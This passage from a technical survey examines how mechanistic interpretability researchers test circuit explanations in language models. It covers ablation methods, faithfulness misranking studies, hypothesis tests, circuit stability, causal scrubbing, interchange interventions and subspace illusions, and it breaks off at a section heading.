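The connection belongs in the circuit if working out positions counts as part of the task. IOI raises a similar question about what the task includes. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given and want to know how the network picks the right name. Whichever they choose, Miller and colleagues think a circuit specified by its edges or positions should be tested using those edges or positions.

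This is a good reason to choose a method before seeing the scores. But it doesn't justify all the variation. The IOI circuit's score rose with the number of sentences used to compute a mean, and using more sentences doesn't change the task. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports several checks together, since the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

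### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value. They distinguish between performance loss from deletion, which removes information the network needs, and from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one or give it a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Ablation is meant to measure the effect of deletion, so spoofing makes a component look more important than it is.

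Their method replaces the activation of component *A* with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))\big].$$

Here *M*_A(*x*, *a*) is the network's output on input *x* when the component's value is *a*, and 𝓛 measures the distance between that output and the full network's normal output *M*(*x*). The constant contains no information about the input. No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss, because a random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses from constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which finds a good constant but not necessarily the best one.

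For the median head or MLP on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resampling. Li and Janson attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing. They also searched for circuits of 1,000 edges. The best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 62 per cent lower than the best under mean ablation, 88 per cent lower than the best under resampling from random prompts and 32 per cent lower than the best using replacements from matched prompts.

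A lower loss alone is weak evidence for the method, since the constants are chosen to lower it. Comparing automatically found circuits with ones that people worked out by hand is more informative. Under the other ablations, automatic searches found IOI circuits with fewer edges and 84 to 85 per cent lower loss than the handmade circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent lower loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other ablations unfairly penalised the handmade circuit. That is plausible, but it assumes that the handmade circuit is close to right, and the completeness results for IOI give some reason to doubt that.

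Optimal ablation measures how well the network could do without the component's information about the input. The fitted constant that replaces the component's output can supply anything useful on every input, such as a general push towards names, so a circuit can score well without producing that push itself. Explaining why the network outputs a name at all would require a different test.

Researchers using this method must still specify how they fit the constants. Li and Janson can fit them together with the circuit, whereas *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits a constant for each component in advance. The best constant for ablating one component alone may not be the best when hundreds are ablated together. *MIB* fits the constants on training data for up to 1,000 steps and selects the version with the lowest loss on separate validation data, which guards against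 overfitting.

### What a report has to state

For someone else to reproduce a faithfulness score, the report has to give:

- the network, the prompts and how many there were;
- the circuit's components, edges and token positions, and anything left running outside it, such as the MLPs;
- whether the test ablated nodes or edges, at which positions, and whether it started from normal or corrupted inputs;
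- the replacement values, including the dataset and sample size behind a mean, the rule for choosing resampled inputs, or the procedure for fitting constants;
- the metric, the score of the fully ablated network if the formula uses it, and the order of averaging and division;
- the spread across prompts and the worst cases.

The circuits in *Circuit Condensation* work when the other edges carry activations from a corrupted prompt. The paper warns that the circuits' size does not show that they would work with all other activity set to zero.

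The IOI circuit's score of 87 per cent is its average logit difference between the two names, divided by the full network's average. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running and replaced head outputs outside the circuit, at each token position, with means over sentences that had the same template and three unrelated names. According to Miller and colleagues, each mean came from about seven sentences.

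## Checking whether the score picks the right circuit

A faithfulness score is useful for choosing between circuits only if the better circuit gets the higher score. Checking this requires a network whose right circuit is already known. Researchers have built some networks around a chosen circuit for this purpose. They also use circuits that people worked out by hand in ordinary language models, such as the IOI circuit, although those may be incomplete. Either kind can serve as a reference circuit, which other circuits are compared against.

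### Networks with a built-in circuit

The right circuit is clearest in networks built with Tracr, the compiler in Miller and colleagues' example, because every weight comes from a written program. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two Tracr networks, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the share of characters that are *x*. A test that rejects the known circuit in such a network is probably faulty. Accepting the circuit is weaker evidence that the test works, because compiled networks lack the complications of trained ones, such as remnants of memorisation or backup heads.

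InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that each come with a specified circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten of them. They call the networks semi-synthetic and note that these don't capture the full complexity of what a language model learns from text.

Even a built-in circuit needs some interpretation. One InterpBench circuit lists only 30 connections, but InterpBench runs its circuits by keeping whole components, including everything they send to the rest of the network. Geng and colleagues needed 587 connections to reproduce that. They left out one task because they couldn't get the two versions to match.

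The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) standardises comparisons between methods for finding circuits. Seth and colleagues describe both *MIB* and InterpBench as benchmarks that rank methods on fixed datasets and can't be extended to a user's own data. Pretrained language models are a more realistic setting for such a ranking, but nobody knows their true circuits. A benchmark that uses them therefore has to rank methods by a score such as faithfulness, and the ranking can't show whether that score picks the right circuit.

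### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng and colleagues tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher faithfulness score. They matched sizes because a larger circuit keeps more of the network and would usually score higher anyway. They used the ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks whose circuits researchers had found by hand: IOI, docstrings, acronyms and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

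Each circuit gets two numbers. *F* is its faithfulness, measured as minus the KL divergence from the full network's output, averaged over 100 validation prompts. *Q* is how often it gives the same answer as the full network on 100 other prompts, with resampled activations outside the circuit. (For Greater-Than, *Q* is the share of answers that are valid.) If *B* is the circuit with the higher *Q* and *W* is the other one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

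$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{and} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited the reference circuits directly instead of using a discovery method. In each circuit, they replaced between one component and 75 per cent of the components with others from outside it. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness misranked, and the average loss in *Q*, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit.

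| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, choosing by faithfulness under zero ablation was slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The design explains part of the contrast between the columns. *Q* is an ablation test with resampled activations, so a faithfulness score that also uses resampling has an advantage. If *Q* had been measured under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without using its mechanism, but they show that *Q* generally falls as a circuit is edited further from the reference. The published IOI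 circuit agreed with the network on 99 per cent of prompts, compared with 66 per cent for versions with a fifth of their connections replaced.

Some ranking errors on InterpBench are too large to be explained by near-ties. On one task, zero ablation scored an edited circuit above the built-in one, which is known to be correct, in 71.7 per cent of comparisons. In those cases, the edited circuit agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the built-in one.

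The second experiment used circuits found by four automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. EAP estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared circuits from the same method. On the four language-model tasks, faithfulness under resampling misranked 13.2 per cent of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9 per cent from EAP, 20.6 per cent from ACDC and 24.4 per cent from EAP-IG. Scoring by logit difference or probability difference gave similar results overall.

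The average loss in *Q* from these misrankings was only 0.9 to 2 points, and with 100 held-out prompts, one point is a single prompt. Many of the pairs were probably so close that a different hundred prompts would have reversed their order. The results are a good reason not to read much into small differences in faithfulness, but they are weaker evidence that faithfulness under resampling picks bad circuits.

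Geng and colleagues think that ablation itself causes many misrankings. Components inside a circuit still take input from components outside it, and ablation replaces that input. A circuit that happens to work well with the replacements can then outscore one that reproduces the network better.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and whose *Q* differed by at least half a point. They then restored the normal values on some randomly chosen connections outside the circuits and scored both circuits again. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair on the validation prompts and checked the successful ones on the held-out prompts. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration put the better circuit first on both sets. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections, typically the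 inputs to a single component.

The replaced inputs therefore contribute to the wrong rankings, but it's hard to know how much. The circuits in a pair differed by only 3.4 points on average, and a close ranking has many chances to flip in 50 attempts. The same search might overturn some correct rankings too. Restored values can also give a circuit information it wouldn't compute itself, so Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better score.

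### Turning the criteria into hypothesis tests

Shi and colleagues designed five statistical tests for a proposed circuit. Each has a null hypothesis, an assumption to be rejected if the data give enough evidence against it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40 to 60 per cent of inputs | Not rejected |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the network's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Not rejected |
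| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the score more than removing a superfluous one does, over 90 per cent of the time | Not rejected for any connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 per cent of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90 per cent of the time | Rejected |

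The minimality test needs examples of superfluous connections, but nobody knows in advance which ones in the circuit are superfluous. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume it does nothing useful, and measure the effect of removing one of its connections.

Both Tracr circuits passed the first three tests. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it predicts "ley"), passed independence and minimality. The docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three.

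Failing the equivalence test isn't necessarily serious. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the network but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails, while one that is far too strong on half the inputs and far too weak on the other half passes. Passing any of the first three tests means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

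The failures in minimality are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

### How much better than a random circuit

For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues compare the proposed circuit with 100 random circuits, each built from random paths from the input to the output. The proposed circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The docstring and induction circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30 per cent of their networks' connections, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits outperformed random circuits containing 90 per cent.

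A proposed circuit can outperform most random circuits that each keep about 90 per cent of a network's connections if it includes the connections the task needs, however many useless ones it also includes. Suppose a task needs 20 particular connections, and a random circuit keeps each connection with a probability of 90 per cent. It keeps all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time, because 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

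The same is true of the network that adds modulo 113. A random choice of five frequencies out of 56 would include none of the five key frequencies about 61 per cent of the time, and the network could not add correctly with such a choice. Nanda and colleagues' ablations of single frequencies are a harder comparison because they leave the other four key frequencies in place.

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to find circuits by removing some of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections while keeping the remaining circuit faithful. He then applied it to seven behaviours it had not seen in training. As a specificity check, he replaced each circuit it found with a random one of the same size and measured the random circuit's normalised faithfulness. The random circuits scored 0.00 for all seven behaviours, no better than a circuit with no connections.

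The specificity check shows that the choice of connections matters, but a circuit can pass it with many unnecessary connections. For a simple syllogism, Khadka's program kept 1,175 connections and reached a faithfulness of 0.83, and this circuit passed the check. After some extra training on that task, the program kept 290 connections and reached 0.92. ACDC reached 0.93 with 108 connections, about one-eleventh as many as the first circuit.

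Khadka's program starts from the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest, so as a tougher baseline he also compared each of its circuits with the same number of connections from the top of that ranking. The program's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. This is a better test of the program than the comparison with random circuits, because the alternative was also a serious attempt to find the circuit.

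### Necessity and recovery of known parts

A necessity check, the simpler form of the completeness test, ablates only the circuit. When Khadka did this, faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04 on all seven behaviours, so each behaviour depended on something in its circuit. Large circuits pass this check easily, since ablating the whole network would also destroy the behaviour.

On IOI and Greater-Than, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the entire network did less damage than ablating only the proposed circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a matched prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

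A recovery check counts how many components from an earlier, human analysis appear in the new circuit. For six behaviours, recovery in Khadka's circuits ranged from 7 of 8 named components to all of them. The seventh behaviour had no published circuit to compare with. The check is useful because the people who named those components weren't trying to maximise his program's reward. But the fraction recovered doesn't penalise extra components, so a circuit that includes the whole network would score 100 per cent.

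A method can recover few of the heads identified in earlier work and still produce a faithful circuit. Seth and colleagues ran six discovery methods on IOI and checked each method's 15 highest-ranked components against 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' analysis. The three gradient-based methods each found nine or ten of these heads. CD-T found none, and 12 of its 15 choices were MLPs. Yet its circuit scored 0.89 on faithfulness when the rest of the network received activations from a corrupted prompt, and 1.00 under zero ablation, the best zero-ablation result of the six methods.

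The two measurements cover different sets of components, so they don't show that CD-T found a second, equally good circuit with none of the known heads. At the setting Seth and colleagues used, the circuits they scored for faithfulness keep about 70 per cent of the network's components, so CD-T's circuit may well include many of the known heads further down its ranking. The reference is also incomplete, since it leaves out the MLPs.

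Seth and colleagues also tested whether faithfulness predicts the effect of acting on a circuit. They deleted 30 per cent of a Llama model, using each of ten ways of ranking components to choose what to delete, and measured how much accuracy the model kept on a set of yes-or-no questions. Rankings with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and they report that the correlation changes sign on other tasks.

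### Sampling error

A researcher can try only a small sample of a language model's possible prompts, and a different sample can lead to a different circuit.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the effect of ablating a connection in GPT-2 small varies between prompts. When they computed the effect exactly, its standard deviation was about half its average. For EAP's faster estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Averaging the exact effects over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5 per cent of the average effect. But a discovery method then has to keep or drop each connection, so even small errors can change which connections near the cut-off it keeps.

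The researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repetition, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. On Greater-Than, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in a small Llama model. The circuits disagreed with the full model's answers about equally often, on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts, but shared only three connections, giving an index of 0.086. This resembles non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues say that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since noise and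 approximation errors can also make the results unstable.

Many of the unstable circuits also matched the full model poorly. Across the resampled datasets, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on an average of 44 per cent of prompts. For IOI in the Llama model, every setting produced a circuit of at most 12 connections that was wrong on more than two-thirds of prompts. Disagreement between circuits that don't work is a problem for the discovery method, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has a stable mechanism.

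Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Seth and colleagues report averages from 0.80 to 0.92 for EAP-IG on six models, but they used only three samples for each model, and their circuits keep about 70 per cent of all components. Two random selections of 70 per cent would have an index of about 0.54, while the index expected by chance for circuits of 20 connections out of 32,000 is close to zero. A fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore much easier to reach with large circuits, so a stability score should come with the value expected by chance.

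Some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG scores connections. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a correction called CEAP. Both methods move the input from a corrupted prompt to a normal one in *K* steps and record each activation *a* and the gradient *g*, which measures how strongly the output responds to that activation. Their scores are

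$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 0, and stays at 1 in the second, when the gradient is 2. EAP-IG gives the activation a score of 1, even though it changed only when it had no effect on the output, while CEAP gives it 0. When Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful.

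A better estimate doesn't help if the network handles the same task in several ways. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared these circuits across templates, the sentence patterns that generate the prompts. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Training a model to use fewer connections did not clearly solve the problem.

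Méloux and colleagues had found that paraphrasing the prompts changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average index of 0.799. They computed one circuit for each dataset, and averaging over many prompts can hide differences between templates, so the two results may be compatible. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one circuit that covers a whole task may be impossible, since a task can be phrased in countless ways. Their evidence comes from only two small models and three simple tasks, but it is enough reason to test a circuit on templates that weren't used to find it.

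## Testing the claimed algorithm with causal interventions

A faithfulness score can show that a network needs certain components for a task, but not what those components compute. Suppose someone claims that two attention heads compare dates, when they actually count words. Ablating the rest of the network gives the same score under either description, because the test doesn't use the description. To test the description, a researcher has to use it to predict what will happen when particular activations change, then change them and check the prediction.

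### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one way to test a claimed algorithm. A hypothesis has three parts: a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of the proposed algorithm, and a list of which parts of the two diagrams match. The researcher then swaps activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap is harmless, and measures the loss.

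Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that reads three numbers and decides whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines their results. Component C also feeds into D but doesn't matter. Take (5, 6, 7) as the starting input, for which the correct answer is yes. One round of causal scrubbing could go like this:

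1. D should have the value "yes". Pick a random input that also gives D the value "yes", such as (1, 8, 2), and continue from there.
2. For (1, 8, 2), A should be "no" and B should be "yes". Pick a separate random input for each that gives it the same value, such as (2, 9, 5) for A and (0, 4, 6) for B.
3. Run A with 2 as its first number and random values for the other two, since only the first number should matter to A. Run B with 4 as its second number and random values for the others.
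4. Run C on a random input.
5. Feed the three activations into D, let the network finish, and compute the loss against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output yes, even though its activations now come from several unrelated inputs. The average loss over many such rounds is the scrubbed loss. Resampling everything outside a circuit, as in the last two sections, corresponds to step 4 alone. Steps 1 to 3 also test what the components inside the circuit do.

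Redwood's researchers report the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%.$$

Here *L*_model is the network's normal loss, and *L*_random is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled so they no longer match the inputs. The formula has the same form as normalised faithfulness.

In the network that adds modulo 113, a researcher could swap the neurons' activity along the ten directions between questions with the same answer, such as 100 + 50 and 20 + 17. Everything else would come from a random question. A commenter on Redwood's post says the modular-arithmetic explanation held up "quite well" under their own version of causal scrubbing, but gives no figures.

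### Recovering 72 per cent and losing to a constant guess

Redwood's researchers tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it is almost always right. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that isn't open. The researchers thought two heads checked the first condition and a third checked the second, and they tested increasingly detailed versions of this idea.

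| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare the counts, a third checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with details of how the first two heads do this | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As above, with details of the third head instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
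| Details of all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The last hypothesis appears to explain nearly three-quarters of the network's performance. But only 26 per cent of the test strings are balanced, so someone who ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would have a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573.$$

That is less than half the 1.22 that remained under the detailed hypothesis. On the percentage scale, the constant guess would score about 87 per cent, higher than two of the five hypotheses and close to another two.

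The scale produces this result because its zero point is a very poor baseline. The network is extremely confident, so shuffling the answers makes it confidently wrong on 39 per cent of them, which incurs large penalties. A cautious guess avoids those penalties without explaining anything about the network.

The researchers acknowledged the problem in a comment and said they should probably have included the comparison. They still consider the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake incurs a large penalty, and they expect it would do much better than a constant guess if someone recalibrated its confidence. Another commenter replied that outsiders shouldn't be expected to care about such numbers without extensive justification.

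The scrubbed network was right on 82 per cent of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74 per cent, so the hypothesis captures something about how the network tells the strings apart. But the original network gets 99.99 per cent right, and scrubbing under the detailed hypothesis removes most of its advantage over the constant guess. Redwood Research describes the hypothesis as "subtly incorrect in several ways", which seems to understate its errors.

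The scores are more useful for comparing similar hypotheses. Adding the check for an opening parenthesis reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65, which suggests that the heads perform that check. But the researchers note that they could not have told from the original score of 88 per cent that the check was missing. Counting parentheses is so closely related to what the heads compute that an incomplete description scored well.

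The method also exposed an explanation that was too simple. Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated pattern, in a two-layer model without MLPs. On text where induction was likely to help, this account recovered only 35 per cent of the loss. A revised account recovered 86 per cent. It let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information flow from the first layer, and accounted for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

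Scores for vague and detailed hypotheses are hard to compare because a detailed hypothesis permits more swaps. The final parenthesis hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs at once. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that they were "pretty confused" about the method's numbers.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a false hypothesis when errors cancel out across inputs. Suppose a network should add four numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time the replacement matches the original and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it correct. In the remaining quarter +1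 replaces −1, which raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss.

Looking at the errors on individual inputs would expose the problem. It is also much less likely in a network that rarely makes mistakes. The modulo-113 network's loss is so close to zero that no swap could lower it enough to hide much damage elsewhere.

Comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original network's outputs, rather than with the correct answers, would also expose the false hypothesis about the last number. But components can cancel each other too. If three components output sin *x*, sin *x* and −sin *x*, a hypothesis that includes only the first reproduces the total exactly but misses the other two. Redwood Research gives the opposing heads in the IOI circuit as a real example. An explanation that omits them can look complete because the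 scrubbed network can still perform well.

A hypothesis can also pass the test because it is too vague. If the hypothesis is only that the whole parenthesis network computes whether a string is balanced, the permitted swaps replace the network's output on one string with its output on another string of the same class, balanced or unbalanced. The loss stays the same, so the hypothesis scores 100 per cent without explaining how the network computes its answer.

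Causal scrubbing can't separate two descriptions of a component that always give the same value. If a component sorts a list, it scores the same whether we hypothesize that it uses quicksort or mergesort. For the modulo-113 network, we might describe the neurons as representing *a* + *b* as a wave of frequency 14 or as an entry in a lookup table. Since 113 is prime, each sum has its own position on the wave, so both descriptions allow exactly the same swaps between questions. The wave description could therefore pass the test even if the waves had nothing to do with how the network adds.

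Splitting a hypothesis into smaller steps makes it more specific and adds more claims that the test can reject. Redwood Research also suggests an adversarial version, in which an opponent may add detail to the hypothesis where it would change the result most. If the proposer has left out something important, the opponent can add it and show its effect.

Another practical limit is that the method can swap only inputs that give a component exactly the same value, so it can't swap two inputs whose values for a continuous quantity are only nearly equal. It also needs a dataset that contains suitable inputs to swap. The modular-addition task has plenty, since 113 questions share each answer, but most long passages of text have no close match.

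One of the developers of causal scrubbing later said that few people had built on it, partly because it is a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. The developer thinks they look bad because they are unimpressive, and said the results persuaded the team to give up interpretability research. The developer still considers causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers.

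### Predicting a changed answer

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should not change the network's answer. Researchers can also make a swap that should change the answer, and use the proposed algorithm to predict the new one. This approach belongs to a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In this theory, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the part of the network that stands for that variable.

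A Stanford AI Lab blog post on this work uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to the result, and that a hidden activation, L3, holds the first sum.

For the input [1, 3, 5], the first sum is 4 and the answer is 9. For [4, 5, 6], the first sum is 9 and the answer is 15. If the first sum in the first calculation is changed from 4 to 9, the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher makes the same change in the network by running it on [1, 3, 5] but giving L3 the value it had on [4, 5, 6]. An output of 14 is evidence that L3 holds the first sum. If L3 had no effect, the output would still be 9.

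This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i;\, L \leftarrow L(s_i)) = A(b_i;\, V \leftarrow V(s_i))\big].$$

In each of *n* pairs, the network runs on input *b*ᵢ, and input *s*ᵢ supplies the replacement value. *N* is the network's answer when activation *L* is replaced with its value on *s*ᵢ, and *A* is the algorithm's answer when the matching variable *V* is replaced in the same way. The indicator is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly, because it may use a different algorithm.

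Causal scrubbing wouldn't reliably catch a hypothesis that gives an unused component an important role, since swapping that component's activations doesn't hurt the model's performance. An interchange intervention would catch the error, because the predicted change in the model's output would not happen.

A swap can still be uninformative if it replaces too much. In the modulo-113 network, copying all the neurons' activations from a run on 60 + 20 into a run on 100 + 50 would change the answer from 37 to 80 whatever algorithm the network used, because almost nothing from 100 + 50 would be left to affect the logits.

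Moving only one wave would be a much better test of rotation. Suppose that the five waves have equal weight, as in the earlier worked example, and that only the *k* = 14 wave comes from 60 + 20. One hand now points to 80 and the other four still point to 37. According to the five-cosine formula, the score for 37 should fall from 5 to 3.53 but remain narrowly the highest. The runner-up should be 15, not 80, with its score rising from 2.39 to 3.49.

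A lookup-table account gives no reason to expect the logit for 15 to rise, so that rise is the most telling part of the result. Interchange intervention accuracy would miss it, because the metric depends only on the winning answer, which is 37 before and after the swap. A test of the rotation account that uses such swaps should compare all 113 logits.

### Searching for the right subspace

The addition example assumes that someone already suspects L3. In a real network, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. For example, the *k* = 14 wave in the modulo-113 network involves 44 neurons, so swapping any one of them would move only a small part of the wave.

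Distributed alignment search learns where the variable is. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), the usual version works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and multiply its activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates them into new coordinates.
2. Reserve a fixed number of the new coordinates for the variable.
3. For a pair of inputs, swap only those coordinates, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
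4. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent so that the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that were not used to adjust the matrix.

The learned transformation is called an alignment map. Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* describes such a search in the language model Alpaca, on a task that requires relating an amount to a lower and an upper limit. The researchers wrote four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly, searched for each algorithm's variables at several layers and token positions, and compared the resulting accuracies. Comparing candidates is more informative than reporting one high score, although several algorithms can align perfectly with the same network (discussed in "Ruling out rival explanations of the same behaviour").

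The search can find variables that nobody could locate by inspecting single neurons. It also means the researcher chooses which part of the network to test based on how well that part passes the test.

### Subspaces that work only during the swap

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a search can create an illusion, in which swapping a subspace changes the answer exactly as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use that subspace to produce it.

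A network with three neurons shows how this can happen. It receives a number *x* and has to output the same number. Neuron 1 holds *x* but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output strongly but is always zero. Neuron 3 holds *x* and supplies the whole output. The output is twice the value of neuron 2, plus the value of neuron 3.

For *x* = 2, the neurons hold (2, 0, 2), and for *x* = 10 they hold (10, 0, 10). If we run the network on *x* = 2 but swap in the average of neurons 1 and 2 from *x* = 10, leaving the difference between them unchanged, the average rises from 1 to 5. Both neurons go up by 4, so the three values become (6, 4, 2). The output is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, as it would be if the swapped subspace had held *x*.

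This works for any two numbers, so the subspace has perfect interchange intervention accuracy. But during the swap, neuron 2 passes on information from neuron 1, which it doesn't do when the network runs normally. Swapping either neuron alone has no effect. The swap therefore shows that someone can control the output through this subspace, but not that the network computes its answer there.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Atticus Geiger, one of the main developers of causal abstraction, is an author of both papers.

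The reply is a good reason not to reject an explanation just because its subspace includes some activity that can't affect the output. But it doesn't remove the problem in the three-neuron network, where the swap creates a route that ordinary inputs never use. A researcher can look for such routes by swapping parts of the subspace separately and by checking whether the resulting activations resemble any that the network normally produces. In the example they don't, because neuron 2 is always zero on ordinary inputs.

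*Parasite Features* (2026) provides further evidence of this problem. It gives theoretical conditions under which linear alignment maps can link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, and it finds such parasitic features in experiments. In one case, an alignment map more flexible than a pure rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper adds that finding a parasitic feature doesn't prove that the real one is absent, since the network may represent it non-linearly.

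### Alignment maps that fit anything

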